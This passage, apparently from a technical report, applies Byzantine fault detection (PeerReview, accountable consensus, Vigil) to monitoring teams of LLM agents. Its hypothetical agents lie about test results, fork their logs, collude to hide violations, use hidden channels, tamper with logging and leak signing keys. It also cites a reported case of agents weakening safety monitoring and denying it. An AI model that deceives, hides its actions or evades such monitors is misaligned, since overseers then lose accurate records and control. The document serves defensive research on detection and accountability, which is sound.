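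Digital signatures prevent a process from inventing messages from others, but they can't make it reveal a message it received, so true connections may still be missing from the record. Misra and Kshemkalyani found that a monitor can reliably detect a connection between two events if some path of messages between them passes only through correct processes. This holds for messages sent to one recipient or to everyone, and, with cryptography, for messages sent to selected groups. Their paper *Detecting Causality in the Presence of Byzantine Processes* (2023) shows that the full problem is solvable in synchronous systems, but the solution requires a known bound on delays, which LLM agents lack.

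How much the impossibility result matters for a team of LLM agents depends on who controls the harness. If one trusted harness runs all seven agents and writes the clocks itself, a deceptive model can lie in its messages but cannot alter their vector timestamps. The result applies in full when agents from different companies run on their own harnesses, or when an agent's tools let it modify the software that keeps its log. Even under a trusted harness, an agent can conceal its influence on another by using a hidden channel, which leaves the same gap in the record. Tamper-evident logs can show that an entry was changed later, but they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

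## What can be proved against an agent that lies?

Suppose the test runner sends its heartbeats on time and answers every request within a minute, but tells the committer that version 7 passed its tests when it failed. A crash detector would never suspect this agent. To catch it, a monitor has to know which messages a correct test runner would have sent. To also convince the other agents or another company, the monitor needs evidence that they can check for themselves.

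### Faults exist only relative to a protocol

Unlike a crash, a Byzantine fault is defined relative to the agent's task. Doudou, Garbinato and Guerraoui (2005), in *Tolerating Arbitrary Failures With State Machine Replication*, imagine a process that correctly runs one agreement algorithm while all the others correctly run a different one. The process is Byzantine with respect to the algorithm the others run. A Byzantine detector therefore has to be designed for a particular protocol, whereas Chandra and Toueg's crash detectors work with any.

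Using a crash detector for crashes and handling other faults separately doesn't work either. Even a perfect crash detector would count a process as correct if it sent heartbeats but none of the messages its algorithm requires, and the other processes could wait for it forever.

Many LLM agents have no protocol in this sense. A prompt that tells the security reviewer to "check changes carefully" doesn't determine which of its messages would be faults. Before a monitor can prove anything, the operator has to write rules that a program can check. For the software team, two such rules could be:

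- The test runner issues one final verdict on each version and sends it to both the committer and the security reviewer.
- The committer merges a version only after it has received a "passed" and an approval for that version.

### Early Byzantine detectors

*Unreliable intrusion detection in distributed computations* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1997) introduced detectors that report which processes an intruder has corrupted, though they may accuse a correct process or miss a corrupted one. According to *Byzantine Failure Detection for Dynamic Distributed Systems* (Santos de Lima, Greve and colleagues, 2010), these detectors look for processes that prevent the algorithm from making progress. They would therefore not catch a test runner that answers promptly but falsely.

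Doudou and colleagues define a similar fault, called muteness. A process is mute towards another if, from some time on, the other receives none of the algorithm's messages from it. This covers a process that has crashed, one that sends only heartbeats, and one that answers everybody except the committer. The detector restarts its timer whenever one of the algorithm's messages arrives. It checks only the message's form, so "version 7 passed" restarts the timer whether or not it is true. The agreement algorithm has to deal with false and contradictory messages itself.

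Muteness detectors work only in protocols where every correct process keeps sending messages. If a correct process may fall silent, the detector would have to suspect it forever because it is silent, and eventually stop suspecting it because it is correct. A security reviewer with nothing to review is silent but correct, so a detector for the software team should run its timer only while a request is open.

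Kihlstrom, Moser and Melliar-Smith covered more kinds of fault in 2003. They call a fault detectable if the process's external behaviour provides evidence of it, and they divide detectable faults into omissions and commissions, according to Santos de Lima and colleagues. A process commits a commission fault if it sends different messages when it should send everyone the same one, or if it sends a message that doesn't conform to the algorithm. The test runner's two conflicting verdicts would be a commission fault. But Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) note in *PeerReview* that the 2003 detector works only with algorithms in which every process relays each new message to all the others. It also produces only suspicions, without evidence that would convince a third party.

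In all these designs, the agreement algorithm and the detector depend on each other. *Consensus in the Presence of Mortal Byzantine Faulty Processes* (Widder, Biely and colleagues, 2011) removes this mutual dependence by assuming that every faulty process eventually crashes, for example because an operator switches it off. The algorithm then needs only a crash detector. A harness that kills misbehaving agents could make the assumption true, but to recognise misbehaviour, something outside the detector would still have to check the agents' behaviour against the protocol.

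### Which faults any detector can catch

In 2009, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, worked out which faults are detectable at all in an asynchronous system. In their model, each node runs a known, deterministic algorithm and signs its messages, and every message eventually arrives. Any number of nodes may be faulty. A detector is an addition to the algorithm that leaves the original messages and their order unchanged. It makes every correct node keep issuing lists of the nodes it considers faulty, and it must meet two conditions:

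- **Completeness:** if a fault occurs, there is a correct node that eventually names one particular suspect in every list it issues.
- **Accuracy:** no correct node ends up permanently on another correct node's lists. It may appear on them repeatedly, but lists without it must also keep coming.

Together, the conditions ensure that any node that stays on a correct node's lists forever is faulty. This accuracy guarantee is weaker than that of Chandra and Toueg's eventually perfect detectors, which cannot be implemented in an asynchronous system.

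Each fault has a group C of correct nodes, which pool their evidence, and a group S of suspects, at least one of which is faulty. The smaller S is, the more precisely the detector has to locate the fault. In one example, nodes F and H should each send D a number between 1 and 10, and D should send the sum to K. If K receives 23, at least one of F, H and D must be faulty. F may have sent 16, H may have sent 18, or D may have added wrongly.

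Nodes can prove only that someone sent a message or received one. A signed message proves that its author sent it, and if the recipient quotes it in a signed message of its own, this proves receipt. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov write φ⁺ for all such positive facts that the nodes in C can prove, and φ± for these facts together with the negative ones, which are that certain messages were never sent or received. They then ask which executions are still possible. Let π(φ, X) be the set of executions that fit the facts φ and in which every node in X is correct, and let N be the set of all nodes. Every fault belongs to exactly one of four classes:

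| Class | Condition | Meaning | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | π(φ±, N) is not empty | All nodes may have been correct | No |
| Ambiguous | π(φ±, N) is empty, π(φ±, C ∪ S) is not | Some node is faulty, but perhaps none in S | No |
| Omission | π(φ±, C ∪ S) is empty, π(φ⁺, C ∪ S) is not | A node in S is faulty, provided that a missing message really is missing | Yes |
| Commission | π(φ⁺, C ∪ S) is empty | Existing messages prove that a node in S is faulty | Yes |

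If nobody else receives the test program's output, the test runner's false "passed" is non-observable, because a correct test runner whose tests had passed would have sent the same message. K's problem is ambiguous if S contains only D, because F or H may be to blame, but it becomes solvable if S contains all three. K can then demand the signed numbers that D received. If D produces an 18 signed by H, H is exposed, and if D produces nothing, D remains under suspicion.

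The proof that non-observable faults are undetectable works like the argument about the silent coder. The nodes in C receive the same messages whether the fault occurs or every node is correct, but completeness requires some suspect to stay on the lists in the first case and accuracy forbids it in the second. The proof for ambiguous faults compares an execution in which a suspect is faulty with one in which all the suspects are correct and another node is faulty.

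Commission faults are easier to handle than omissions because evidence of them is permanent. Once the evidence rules out every execution in which the suspects are innocent, later messages can't make one possible again. Evidence of an omission is always provisional, since the missing message may still arrive. The next section covers how to assign blame when a whole group falls silent.

### What detection costs

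Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also calculated the cost of detection, in the worst case, as the number of messages that correct nodes must send for each message of the original algorithm. With n nodes, of which at most f are faulty, the exact figures are:

| Fault | Each node keeps its own list | All correct nodes must agree on whom to accuse |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | f + 2 | f + 2 |
| Omission | 3f + 4 | (n − 1)² |

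The overhead grows with f because evidence must reach f + 1 nodes to be certain of reaching a correct one. Agreement adds no overhead for commission faults, since a node that receives a proof can forward it and every recipient will reach the same conclusion. Agreement does add overhead for suspicions of omission, because in the worst case each message arrives late enough to cause a false suspicion, which all correct nodes then have to withdraw together. The figure of (n − 1)² applies when half the nodes or more may be faulty. If a majority is sure to be correct, the nodes can delegate detection to 2f + 1 of them, which should reduce the overhead to about n(2f + 1).

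For the team of seven with at most two faulty agents, detection takes up to 4 messages per original message for commission faults and 10 for omissions. With 100 agents and at most ten faulty, it takes up to 12 and 34. Detection is practical for LLM agents because the harness can exchange these messages without calling a model. Agreement on omissions, where every participant holds the same list of silent agents at all times, would take about 2,100 messages per original message in the larger group, which is a good reason not to require it.

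### PeerReview

PeerReview, built by Haeberlen and colleagues, is a working system of this kind. Each node keeps a log of everything it sends and receives. The log is tamper-evident, which means that a node can still alter it but can't do so without leaving proof. Each entry has a number s, a type t and a content c, and the system computes a hash for entry k from the hash of the entry before it:

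h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k))

The sign ‖ joins pieces of data, and H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. Finding two inputs with the same hash is practically impossible, so changing entry 12 changes the hash of every later entry. With each message, a node also sends an authenticator, which is its signature on the entry's number and hash. Signing entry 41 therefore commits the test runner to all 41 entries.

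The recipient logs the message too and returns a signed acknowledgement. Each side then holds proof that the other has recorded the exchange. A log entry for a received message must contain the sender's authenticator, so a node can't invent messages from others.

Each node also has a set of witnesses, other nodes that check its behaviour. At least one must be correct if the node itself is faulty, so three witnesses are enough for a team with at most two faulty participants. They do three things:

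1. **Check for a second log.** All nodes forward the authenticators they receive to the witnesses, who ask the node for the part of its log that connects them. If the authenticators don't fit one unbroken chain, the node has kept two versions of its log.
2. **Replay the log.** The witnesses start a reference implementation, a trusted copy of the node's program, from a saved state and feed it the logged inputs. If its outputs differ from the logged ones, the node has deviated from its program.
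3. **Pass on unanswered requests.** If a node doesn't acknowledge a message or hand over its log, the witnesses repeat the request and treat the node as suspected until it answers.

Each node rates every other node as trusted, suspected or exposed. It rates a node as exposed when it has proof of misbehavior that any correct node can check, and a correct node never gets this rating. It rates a node as suspected when that node has not given an answer it owes, and the suspected node can clear itself by answering. Correct nodes can refuse to communicate with a suspected node until it answers, so a liar gains little by withholding its log.

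If a faulty node's misbehaviour affects a correct node, PeerReview eventually exposes or permanently suspects the faulty node or an accomplice. The guarantee includes accomplices because the only node that received the incriminating message may also be faulty. For instance, a committer that colludes with a coder can hide the coder's violation, but it then risks being suspected or exposed itself.

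If PeerReview must guarantee that it will catch every observable fault, its message traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits it to systems of a few hundred nodes. Accepting a small risk greatly reduces this traffic. For example, if 10% of 1,000 agents may be faulty, a full guarantee takes 100 witnesses per agent. By the paper's formula, nine witnesses per agent are enough if the operator accepts a one-in-a-million chance that some agent has only faulty witnesses.

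Detection also takes fewer machines and messages than preventing faulty nodes from affecting the result. An earlier report, *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2006), compares PeerReview with a well-known protocol that hides Byzantine faults from users. To handle two faulty nodes, that protocol needs seven machines and 92 messages per request, while PeerReview needs three machines and 12 messages. But PeerReview finds a fault only after the fault has affected a correct node, so irreversible actions still need approval in advance.

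### Two verdicts on version 7

Suppose the test runner tells the committer "version 7, run 3: passed" and the security reviewer "version 7, run 3: failed". Each message is validly signed and looks normal to its recipient. But the protocol requires the test runner to send both agents the same final verdict, so no correct run could produce both messages. Together they prove a commission fault, which the monitor can confirm by checking the two signatures and that one rule.

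The test runner may try to hide the contradiction by keeping two logs. Suppose the logs share their first 40 entries, but entry 41 records "passed" in one and "failed" in the other. The committer and the reviewer then hold authenticators for two different entries numbered 41. Once a witness has both authenticators, they prove that the test runner forked its log, without anyone needing to read the verdicts. If the test runner keeps a single log containing both verdicts, the replay exposes the violation. If it refuses to show its log, it stays suspected.

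The proof depends on details an operator must settle beforehand. Without a run number, the test runner could reply that the tests are unreliable and that it ran them twice. If the protocol allowed corrections, "failed" could be a legitimate update of "passed". The two messages must also reach the same place. If the committer and the reviewer never compare or forward what they received, each will continue to trust the test runner. To prevent this, the protocol can require the reviewer to include the signed test verdict in its approval. The committer would then receive both verdicts before merging and could stop the merge.

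The two messages don't show which verdict is true, so the monitor has to run the tests again to find out whether version 7 works. They also don't show that the test runner meant to deceive anyone, since a model could send the same two messages if it lost track of its earlier answer after its harness compressed its context.

### Replaying an agent that samples its output

PeerReview's replay assumes that a correct node always produces the same outputs from the same inputs, but an LLM that samples its output can produce different ones. If a witness replays the security reviewer's log, the model may word its verdict differently or reach the opposite one, although nobody tampered with anything. A witness that treated every difference as proof would expose correct agents, which PeerReview must never do.

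Recording the random seed removes part of the difference. The agent mustn't choose its own seed, because it could try many until one produced the answer it wanted. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) addressed this problem for other randomised systems with a generator that lets an auditor check past numbers but keeps future ones unpredictable. In an LLM team, the harness could simply draw the seed and log it.

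Even with a fixed seed, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, because the arithmetic can vary. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change a sum slightly. Model servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt to the same model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

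An auditor can also tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that gives a trusted copy of the model the same context and seed, then measures how far the recorded tokens differ from the ones the copy would have chosen. Rounding causes a few small differences, whereas a different model or a wrong setting causes many. With about 300 tokens of output, the method could reliably detect when a provider had substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model. This evidence is statistical, so the operator has to set a threshold and accept some risk of a false accusation.

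These methods make replay work for one purpose, checking that a given text came from a given model and context. They can reveal that someone swapped the model, edited its output or left out part of the prompt. An auditor needs access to the model's weights to use these methods, so only the provider can do the full check for a closed model.

Replay can't establish that an agent's text is true. PeerReview defines correct behaviour as whatever the reference implementation does. If the reference implementation is the model itself, a model that lies will produce the same lie in the replay and pass. Even perfectly reproducible inference would therefore not expose the test runner's false "passed".

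Replaying only the harness makes more sense. PeerReview already separates the part of a node that it checks from an application that it doesn't. For an LLM agent, the harness can log each model reply and tool result as an outside input, and the witness can feed these inputs to a trusted copy of the harness without running a model. The witness can then check whether the harness delivered every message, applied the list of permitted tools and blocked unapproved merges, but not whether the model's replies were good.

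### Rules that make a lie provable

PeerReview detects only departures from the protocol, so it misses actions that follow the protocol but defeat its purpose. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage system in which users declare how much space they will contribute. If the protocol allows "zero", nobody can expose a user who contributes nothing. Their other example is a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, which the other nodes can't detect because they can't check its instruments. Similarly, the other agents can't detect a false "passed" from the test runner unless the protocol requires it to supply evidence for the result.

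Suppose the test program signs its own output, and the test runner must attach this output to its verdict. If the test runner attaches a signed "failed" to a verdict of "passed", the message itself proves the fault. A verdict with no output attached also proves a fault, because no correct test runner could have sent it. The attachment requirement therefore turns a non-observable lie into a commission fault. The test program must run where the agent can't alter it, and its signature should cover the version number so that the test runner can't reuse an old pass.

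The same method works for skipped steps. If a merge announcement must contain the signed approval, the monitor can detect a missing approval from the announcement alone. Without that requirement, the monitor has to establish that no approval exists, and the committer can always claim to have received one. Doudou and colleagues use such attachments, called certificates, in their agreement algorithm. A coordinator that says it has the required support must attach the signed messages that prove it.

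| Accusation | Evidence that a third party can check |
|---|---|
| The test runner gave two final verdicts on one run | The two signed messages |
| The test runner misreported a result | Its verdict and the test program's signed output |
| The committer merged without approval | A merge announcement with no valid approval attached |
| The second coder called a forbidden tool | The harness's record of the call and the list of permitted tools |
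| The reviewer approved a change without opening the files | A complete harness log with no such read before the approval |
| The reviewer read the files and misjudged them | None |
| The test runner intended to deceive | None |

Messages can't prove the last two accusations because a correct run could contain the same messages. The protocol requires the reviewer to give a verdict after reading the code, and a bad verdict still satisfies that rule. A monitor could ask another model to review the same change, but a disagreement wouldn't prove either review wrong. An agent that follows every rule but regularly does poor work needs a different kind of test, which a later section discusses.

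An operator can remove an agent without proving a motive. Two conflicting verdicts are enough reason to stop relying on the test runner, whatever caused them. Motive matters more in deciding what to do next, because a confused agent may need only a better summary of its earlier work, while a deceptive one may look for a rule it can evade.

### Who writes the log

All this evidence depends on a log that the accused agent can't write. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring and that one of them falsely denied doing so. An agent's account of its own actions is just another message, so the harness has to record each tool call as it passes through.

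PeerReview lets each node keep its own log because every message has a second party who can contradict it, but a tool call may have no second party. If the second coder deletes a local file and doesn't log it, no other agent holds an authenticator for the deletion. The harness carried out the call, so it can record what the coder would omit. The harness should write the entry before it starts the tool, because a tool that disables logging could otherwise keep its own use from being recorded.

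The harness must also keep the signing keys out of the model's context and away from its tools. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov assume that no correct node ever reveals its key. An LLM agent that could read its key might paste the key into a message after reading a malicious web page, and anyone who received the message could then sign verdicts in the agent's name. If the harness holds the keys, it can refuse to sign anything it hasn't logged.

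A signature from one company's harness proves little to another company, because whoever controls the harness can sign messages that no model wrote, or rewrite the log before anyone else receives an authenticator. The two companies can limit how much of its log either can rewrite later by acting as witnesses for each other and exchanging authenticators frequently.

They can also move the signing to hardware that neither the agent nor the harness can alter. In *TNIC*, Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) put a small trusted component into a network card. It gives each outgoing message an unforgeable code and a number that it never reuses, and the receiving card accepts only the message with the next expected number. This prevents the software on a compromised machine from replaying, reordering or silently replacing messages. Giantsidi and colleagues built a version of PeerReview on these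 cards, and across four systems measured up to six times the throughput of versions that relied on protected areas of the main processor. The card would still number and authenticate a false "passed" like any other message, so the verdict also needs the test program's signed output.

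## When a group stalls, can the agents responsible be identified?

Suppose seven monitors, run by different companies, keep a shared log of decisions about which agents may change a common codebase. The monitors sign their votes, and a decision needs votes from five monitors, so the protocol tolerates two faulty ones. If three or more are faulty, the log may contain contradictory decisions or stop growing because too few votes arrive. Either way, the operators will want to know which monitors to replace. Theorists call a protocol accountably safe if it identifies culprits after a contradiction, and accountably live if it does so after a stall.

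### Contradictory decisions

If seven monitors vote on whether to revoke the second coder's access, and five sign "revoke" and five sign "keep" in the same round, at least three signed both. A correct monitor votes only once per round, so the signatures prove that those monitors are faulty, however late any message was. In general, a protocol with n = 3t + 1 participants that tolerates t faulty ones needs 2t + 1 votes for a decision, and any two sets of 2t + 1 participants share at least t + 1.

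Polygraph builds on this argument. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021) describes it as an extension of PBFT, a classic agreement protocol for Byzantine faults. According to *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023), Polygraph solves consensus if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty, and if two correct participants ever decide differently, every correct participant eventually identifies at least a third of the participants as culprits.

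Contradictions between rounds are harder to trace. Suppose monitors A to E vote to revoke access in round 1 and lock that decision, and C, D and E are faulty. In round 4, the leader asks everyone which decision they have locked. C, D and E conceal their locks, while F and G truthfully report that they never locked "revoke". The leader then proposes "keep", and C to G vote for it. Nobody has voted twice in one round, but C, D and E have each signed both a vote to revoke and a report that contradicts it. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that in the signed version of PBFT, one correct participant's records are enough to prove the contradiction if at most 2t participants are faulty.

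Small details of a protocol determine whether such evidence exists. One version of PBFT authenticates votes with codes that only the sender and recipient can check. Sheng and colleagues prove that nobody can convict any culprit in this version, even with the records of every correct participant. They also compare three versions of another protocol, HotStuff, that reach agreement equally well. If each vote includes the round number of the earlier votes that justify it, one participant's records expose t + 1 culprits. If votes contain no link to those earlier votes, the records expose at most one.

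Tendermint, which many blockchains use, has a similar gap. It can prove double voting but not "amnesia", where a participant ignores its own lock and supports another decision without the votes that would justify the change (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026, *SoK*). Designers can close such gaps, because any partially synchronous protocol can be extended to provide accountable safety without further timing assumptions, as long as nobody can forge signatures (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025, *Accountable Liveness*).

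A harness may instead keep its records in an ordinary database that tolerates only crashes, where one deceptive machine can cause a contradiction. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence-keeping to Raft and Paxos, the protocols behind many such databases. After a contradiction, a central auditor reads every machine's records and can always prove that at least one machine broke the protocol. The modified Raft reached 87.8% of the original's peak throughput and added 44 milliseconds of delay, which is negligible compared with an agent's turn.

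### Punishing silence without proof

If the log stops because three monitors send nothing, there are no contradictory signatures to find. PeerReview would list the three only as suspected until they answered.

Some blockchains penalise silence anyway. In the software that many Tendermint chains use, a participant whose votes appear in too few recent blocks loses its place for a set period and may lose part of its deposit. But the next block's proposer only has to record a minimum number of votes and can choose which others to include. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi point out that a single proposer can therefore omit a correct participant's vote, and no later proposer can add it. A participant that voted on time may then be penalised. Ethereum gradually reduces the deposits of absent participants when its log stops, a method that Lewis-Pye and colleagues describe as a heuristic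 without clear guarantees.

### A limit on how often the network is bad

Assigning blame for a stall first requires a definition of a stall that a finite log can satisfy. A missing decision may always come later, so Lewis-Pye and colleagues set a deadline. In the seven-monitor group, a stall has occurred if more than two correct monitors still lack a request in their logs when the deadline passes.

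They also need an assumption about delays, because under ordinary partial synchrony any missing vote might be late. Their model divides time into periods of equal length. A period is synchronous if the network meets a known delay bound Δ throughout it. In any sufficiently long window of consecutive periods, at most a fraction x may be asynchronous, and the monitors know both x and the length of the window. Setting x = 0 gives a synchronous network, and setting x = 1 gives ordinary partial synchrony.

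For the Internet, Lewis-Pye and colleagues think it is plausible to use a Δ of seconds, periods of tens of seconds, a window of tens of hours, and an x of tens of percentage points.

If x is below 1, every message arrives within one window, so the monitors could use a synchronous protocol that allows a whole window for each message. Some of these protocols never stall, even if almost all the monitors are faulty. But each decision could take tens of hours, and the monitors could contradict each other if a message took longer than a window.

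### When blame for a stall is possible

Lewis-Pye and colleagues rule out such protocols by requiring the usual guarantees under partial synchrony. When fewer than a third of the participants are faulty, the protocol must never produce a contradiction and must decide within a small multiple of Δ once the network is stable. Under these requirements, they prove that accountable liveness is possible if and only if x < 1/2 and f < n/2, where f is the largest number of the n participants that may be faulty. Blame matters only when at least a third are faulty, because the protocol doesn't stall with fewer.

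The limit on f follows from symmetry. Suppose three of six monitors are faulty and stop communicating with the three correct ones. If the correct three could produce a proof of the faulty three's guilt, the faulty three could run the same steps among themselves and produce an equally good proof against the correct three. This holds even if the network is always synchronous.

The limit on x has a similar explanation. Suppose that, among the same seven monitors, A, B and C communicate with G in the first half of a window while D, E and F are cut off, and that the reverse is true in the second half. Only four monitors can vote together at any time, so the log stalls. D, E and F could have faked their silence in the first half, with the network failing in the second. Or the network could have failed in the first half, with A, B and C faking their silence in the second. Both explanations involve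 three faulty monitors and a network that fails half the time, and G receives the same messages in both. Any proof against one group could therefore wrongly identify correct monitors as faulty.

### How the monitors assign blame

Lewis-Pye and colleagues start from Tendermint, where a leader proposes a decision in each round and the others vote on it twice. They add a third vote, in which each monitor reports whether its log now contains every request it had received when the round began. The monitors also keep sending each other signed copies of the messages they have received.

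Extra waiting time in each round lets a monitor, A, work out what the other agents must have received. If A has the proposal by time 3Δ and passes it on, D must have it by 4Δ, when the first vote is due. D's vote should then reach A by 5Δ. If it doesn't, and D had no lock that would justify refusing the proposal, A blames D.

When the network is synchronous, correct monitors never blame each other. If the leader is also correct but the round makes no progress, all correct monitors blame the same group of at least n/3 faulty ones. A faulty leader can stop a round from progressing without exposing the other faulty monitors, so the procedure counts blame over periods of several rounds. If leaders are chosen at random and only a minority are faulty, the chance that every leader in a ten-round period is faulty is less than one in a thousand.

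Suppose there are 30 monitors, at most 12 of them faulty, and x is 0.4. The log has stalled for a window of 100 periods. Leaving aside the rare periods with only faulty leaders, the procedure works as follows:

1. For each period, list the monitors that at least n − f = 18 others blame.
2. Discard any period whose list has fewer than n/3 = 10 names.
3. Keep a remaining period only if its list shares at least 8 names with the lists of more than 40 periods.
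4. Convict every monitor that is on the lists of more than 40% of the periods that are left.

At least 60 periods are synchronous, and all of them remain after the second and third steps. The list for each contains at least 10 of the 12 faulty monitors and no other monitors, so any two of these lists share at least 8 monitors. Correct monitors can appear only on the lists for asynchronous periods, which make up at most 40% of the remaining periods, so the procedure never identifies a correct monitor as faulty.

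The discarding steps prevent faulty monitors from avoiding identification by taking turns to be silent. With 14 faulty monitors and x = 0.45, ten could be silent in each synchronous period and rotate so that none exceeded the limit. But the third step keeps an asynchronous period only if its list shares at least 2n/3 − f names with a synchronous period's list. This minimum is 6 when f = 14, so every asynchronous list that is kept also contains at least 6 faulty monitors.

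The number of convictions follows by counting. In the worst case, all 100 periods survive, 60 with 10 faulty monitors listed and 40 with 8, which makes 920 listings. A monitor that escapes conviction is on at most 40 lists, and a convicted one on at most 100. If k of the 12 are convicted, then 100k + 40(12 − k) ≥ 920, so k is at least 8. The general formula, ignoring a small allowance for periods without a correct leader, gives the same answer:

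f − ⌊(1 + x)(f − n/3) / (1 − x)⌋ = 12 − ⌊1.4 × 2 / 0.6⌋ = 12 − 4 = 8

| Asynchronous share x | Convictions guaranteed if f = 12 | Convictions guaranteed if f = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 5 |

A decision among 30 monitors needs 21 votes, so ten monitors can stall the log by staying silent while their accomplices follow every rule. No procedure could therefore guarantee identifying more than ten of the monitors responsible.

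Convictions for silence are weaker than those for double voting because they are valid only if the limits on x and f held. A convicted monitor can always argue that the network was worse than the operators assumed, which is no defense against two contradictory signatures. The evidence also takes longer to collect. With a 20-hour window, a complete proof may take about 60 hours from the original request.

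### Silence towards only some monitors

A faulty monitor can also withhold its votes from a few monitors and behave normally towards the rest. If those that receive the votes forward them, the log keeps growing, but the faulty monitor remains in the group and can try again. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies when such selective silence can be punished.

Suppose A and B complain that D never sends them its votes, while C, E, F and G receive everything. Either D is withholding votes, or A and B are discarding them and lying. The other four have the same evidence in both cases, even if the network is synchronous. Since the seven-monitor protocol must allow for two liars, two complaints don't prove that D is faulty. More generally, no protocol that tolerates t faulty participants can guarantee that it will identify a faulty participant that is silent towards t or fewer correct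 participants.

In Vigil, every monitor publishes a signed list of the votes it received in each round. Two monitors count as connected only if each confirms the other's vote, and a monitor must produce the signed votes if another challenges its list. Each monitor then repeatedly removes any monitor with too few connections and accuses those it has removed. When the network is synchronous, correct monitors all stay connected to one another, so they never accuse each other.

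Cheng and colleagues tested Vigil on cloud servers in Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo. In one test, 12 of 31 nodes were faulty, and the operators had set the system to tolerate a node staying silent towards up to 15 others. Vigil convicted no nodes when each faulty node ignored 15 or fewer correct nodes, and convicted all 12 faulty nodes when each ignored 16. Vigil counts an accusation only if a majority supports it. With 2% of messages lost, a threshold of t + 1 accusers would have falsely accused 91.2% of the correct nodes, compared with 0.002% under the majority rule.

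In another test, with 46 nodes, 5 of 50 rounds were too asynchronous to use, for a measured x of 0.10, although the network lost only 3.9% of messages. Vigil convicted ten correct nodes when an accusation by a large enough majority in one usable round was enough to convict. It convicted none when nodes had to be accused in at least 16% of rounds. But when 20 of the 46 nodes were faulty, the most that the settings allowed, Vigil convicted correct nodes even with a 20% threshold: one under one pattern of attack and seven under another. Delays had left these nodes accused in more than 20% of the rounds.

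A faulty node that stays below the threshold can continue indefinitely, and the others have to keep forwarding votes. With 31 nodes and the lowest threshold, this can require 1,100 forwarded votes per round of voting.

The limit on detecting selective silence assumes that nobody can observe the channels between others. It doesn't apply to a team whose messages all pass through one trusted harness, because the harness can check whether D sent its votes to A and B. It matters when several companies run their own harnesses and none trusts the others' records.

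### Which stalls among LLM agents the theorem covers

The theorem applies to protocols that keep an ordered log, where fixed rules determine who must send which vote and when. LLM groups do stall in experiments, as a later section describes, but free conversation has no such rules. If the planner and the coders keep discussing a login page without finishing it, no rule determines whose message is missing. For such stalls, the theorem suggests only by analogy that assigning blame for silence requires a deadline and a network that usually meets it. The theorem can apply directly to task assignments, approvals and merges if an operator records them in a log that several harnesses maintain by vote.

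Long tool calls are a problem even then. In the model of Lewis-Pye and colleagues, all delay comes from the network, and a correct participant always votes on time. A correct agent that can't vote during an hour-long test run would therefore be blamed even though the network was working. To protect it, the operators would have to count its absence as a message delay. If each of 30 agents were independently unavailable in 5% of periods, at least one would be unavailable in 79% of them. x would then be far above 1/2, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

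The procedure might still work in this case, because each correct agent would be blamed in about 5% of periods, well below the 40% needed for a conviction. An agent that spent half its time in test runs would be at greater risk of conviction.

The operators could instead make Δ long enough for a full agent turn. With the 1,000-second turn used earlier, a round of 12Δ would last 3 hours 20 minutes, and 100 periods of ten rounds each would take more than four months. Letting the harness vote while the model is busy is more practical, and works for anything ordinary software can check, such as whether an approval has a valid signature. With a Δ of one second, the same 100 periods would take 3 hours 20 minutes.

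### Estimating x, and outages at a shared provider

Operators can estimate x from their harnesses' logs by counting the periods in which any message took longer than Δ. They should use the worst window rather than the average, because the theorem requires the limit to hold in every window. A day-long outage once a year barely affects the annual average, but it raises x to 1 for a one-day window. The count shouldn't depend on the monitors' own reports, since a faulty monitor can falsely attribute its silence to the network. Instead, each harness could send a small test request to every model provider in each period and log the response time. A longer Δ would lower x but also lengthen the window needed for a conviction.

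Past measurements provide the least information about long outages, which are rare but the most dangerous for correct monitors. If ten correct monitors are late at different times, they seldom appear on the same list, and the second step discards most lists that contain only them. If all ten depend on the same model provider, an outage silences them at once, just as a coordinated attack would.

Suppose such an outage lasts for 45 of the 100 periods, and ten faulty monitors stay silent for the other 55. The log stalls in all 100 periods, both groups exceed the 40% limit, and the procedure convicts all twenty monitors. If the outage had lasted 40 periods or fewer, the third step would have discarded those periods, and the procedure would have convicted only the faulty monitors.

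Test requests from other companies could show that the provider was down, but not that a particular monitor would have voted if the provider had been up. It is safer to have no more than nine of the 30 monitors depend on the same provider, so that one provider's outage alone can't stall the log. The other 21 can still reach a decision, but only if all of them are working.

Correctly identifying the silent monitors doesn't restart the log. Removing them takes 21 votes, and the group has stalled because it can't collect that many. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) notes that even with valid proofs of guilt, correct participants may not agree on a list of culprits, so its protocol includes a separate recovery procedure. That procedure relies on the much longer delay bound of a whole window. Lewis-Pye and colleagues suggest using it after stalls as well, or having people outside the group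 replace the convicted members.

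## How many faulty members can a group of monitors tolerate when delays are unbounded?

Seven monitors, A to G, have to decide whether to revoke the second coder's access, and an intruder may control some of them. A compromised monitor can vote against the evidence, send different votes to different monitors or stay silent. The others don't know which monitors are compromised, and they can't set a deadline for votes because delays have no known bound. A simple count explains why the seven-monitor groups in the previous section needed five votes for a decision and tolerated two faulty members.

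### Why more than two-thirds must be correct

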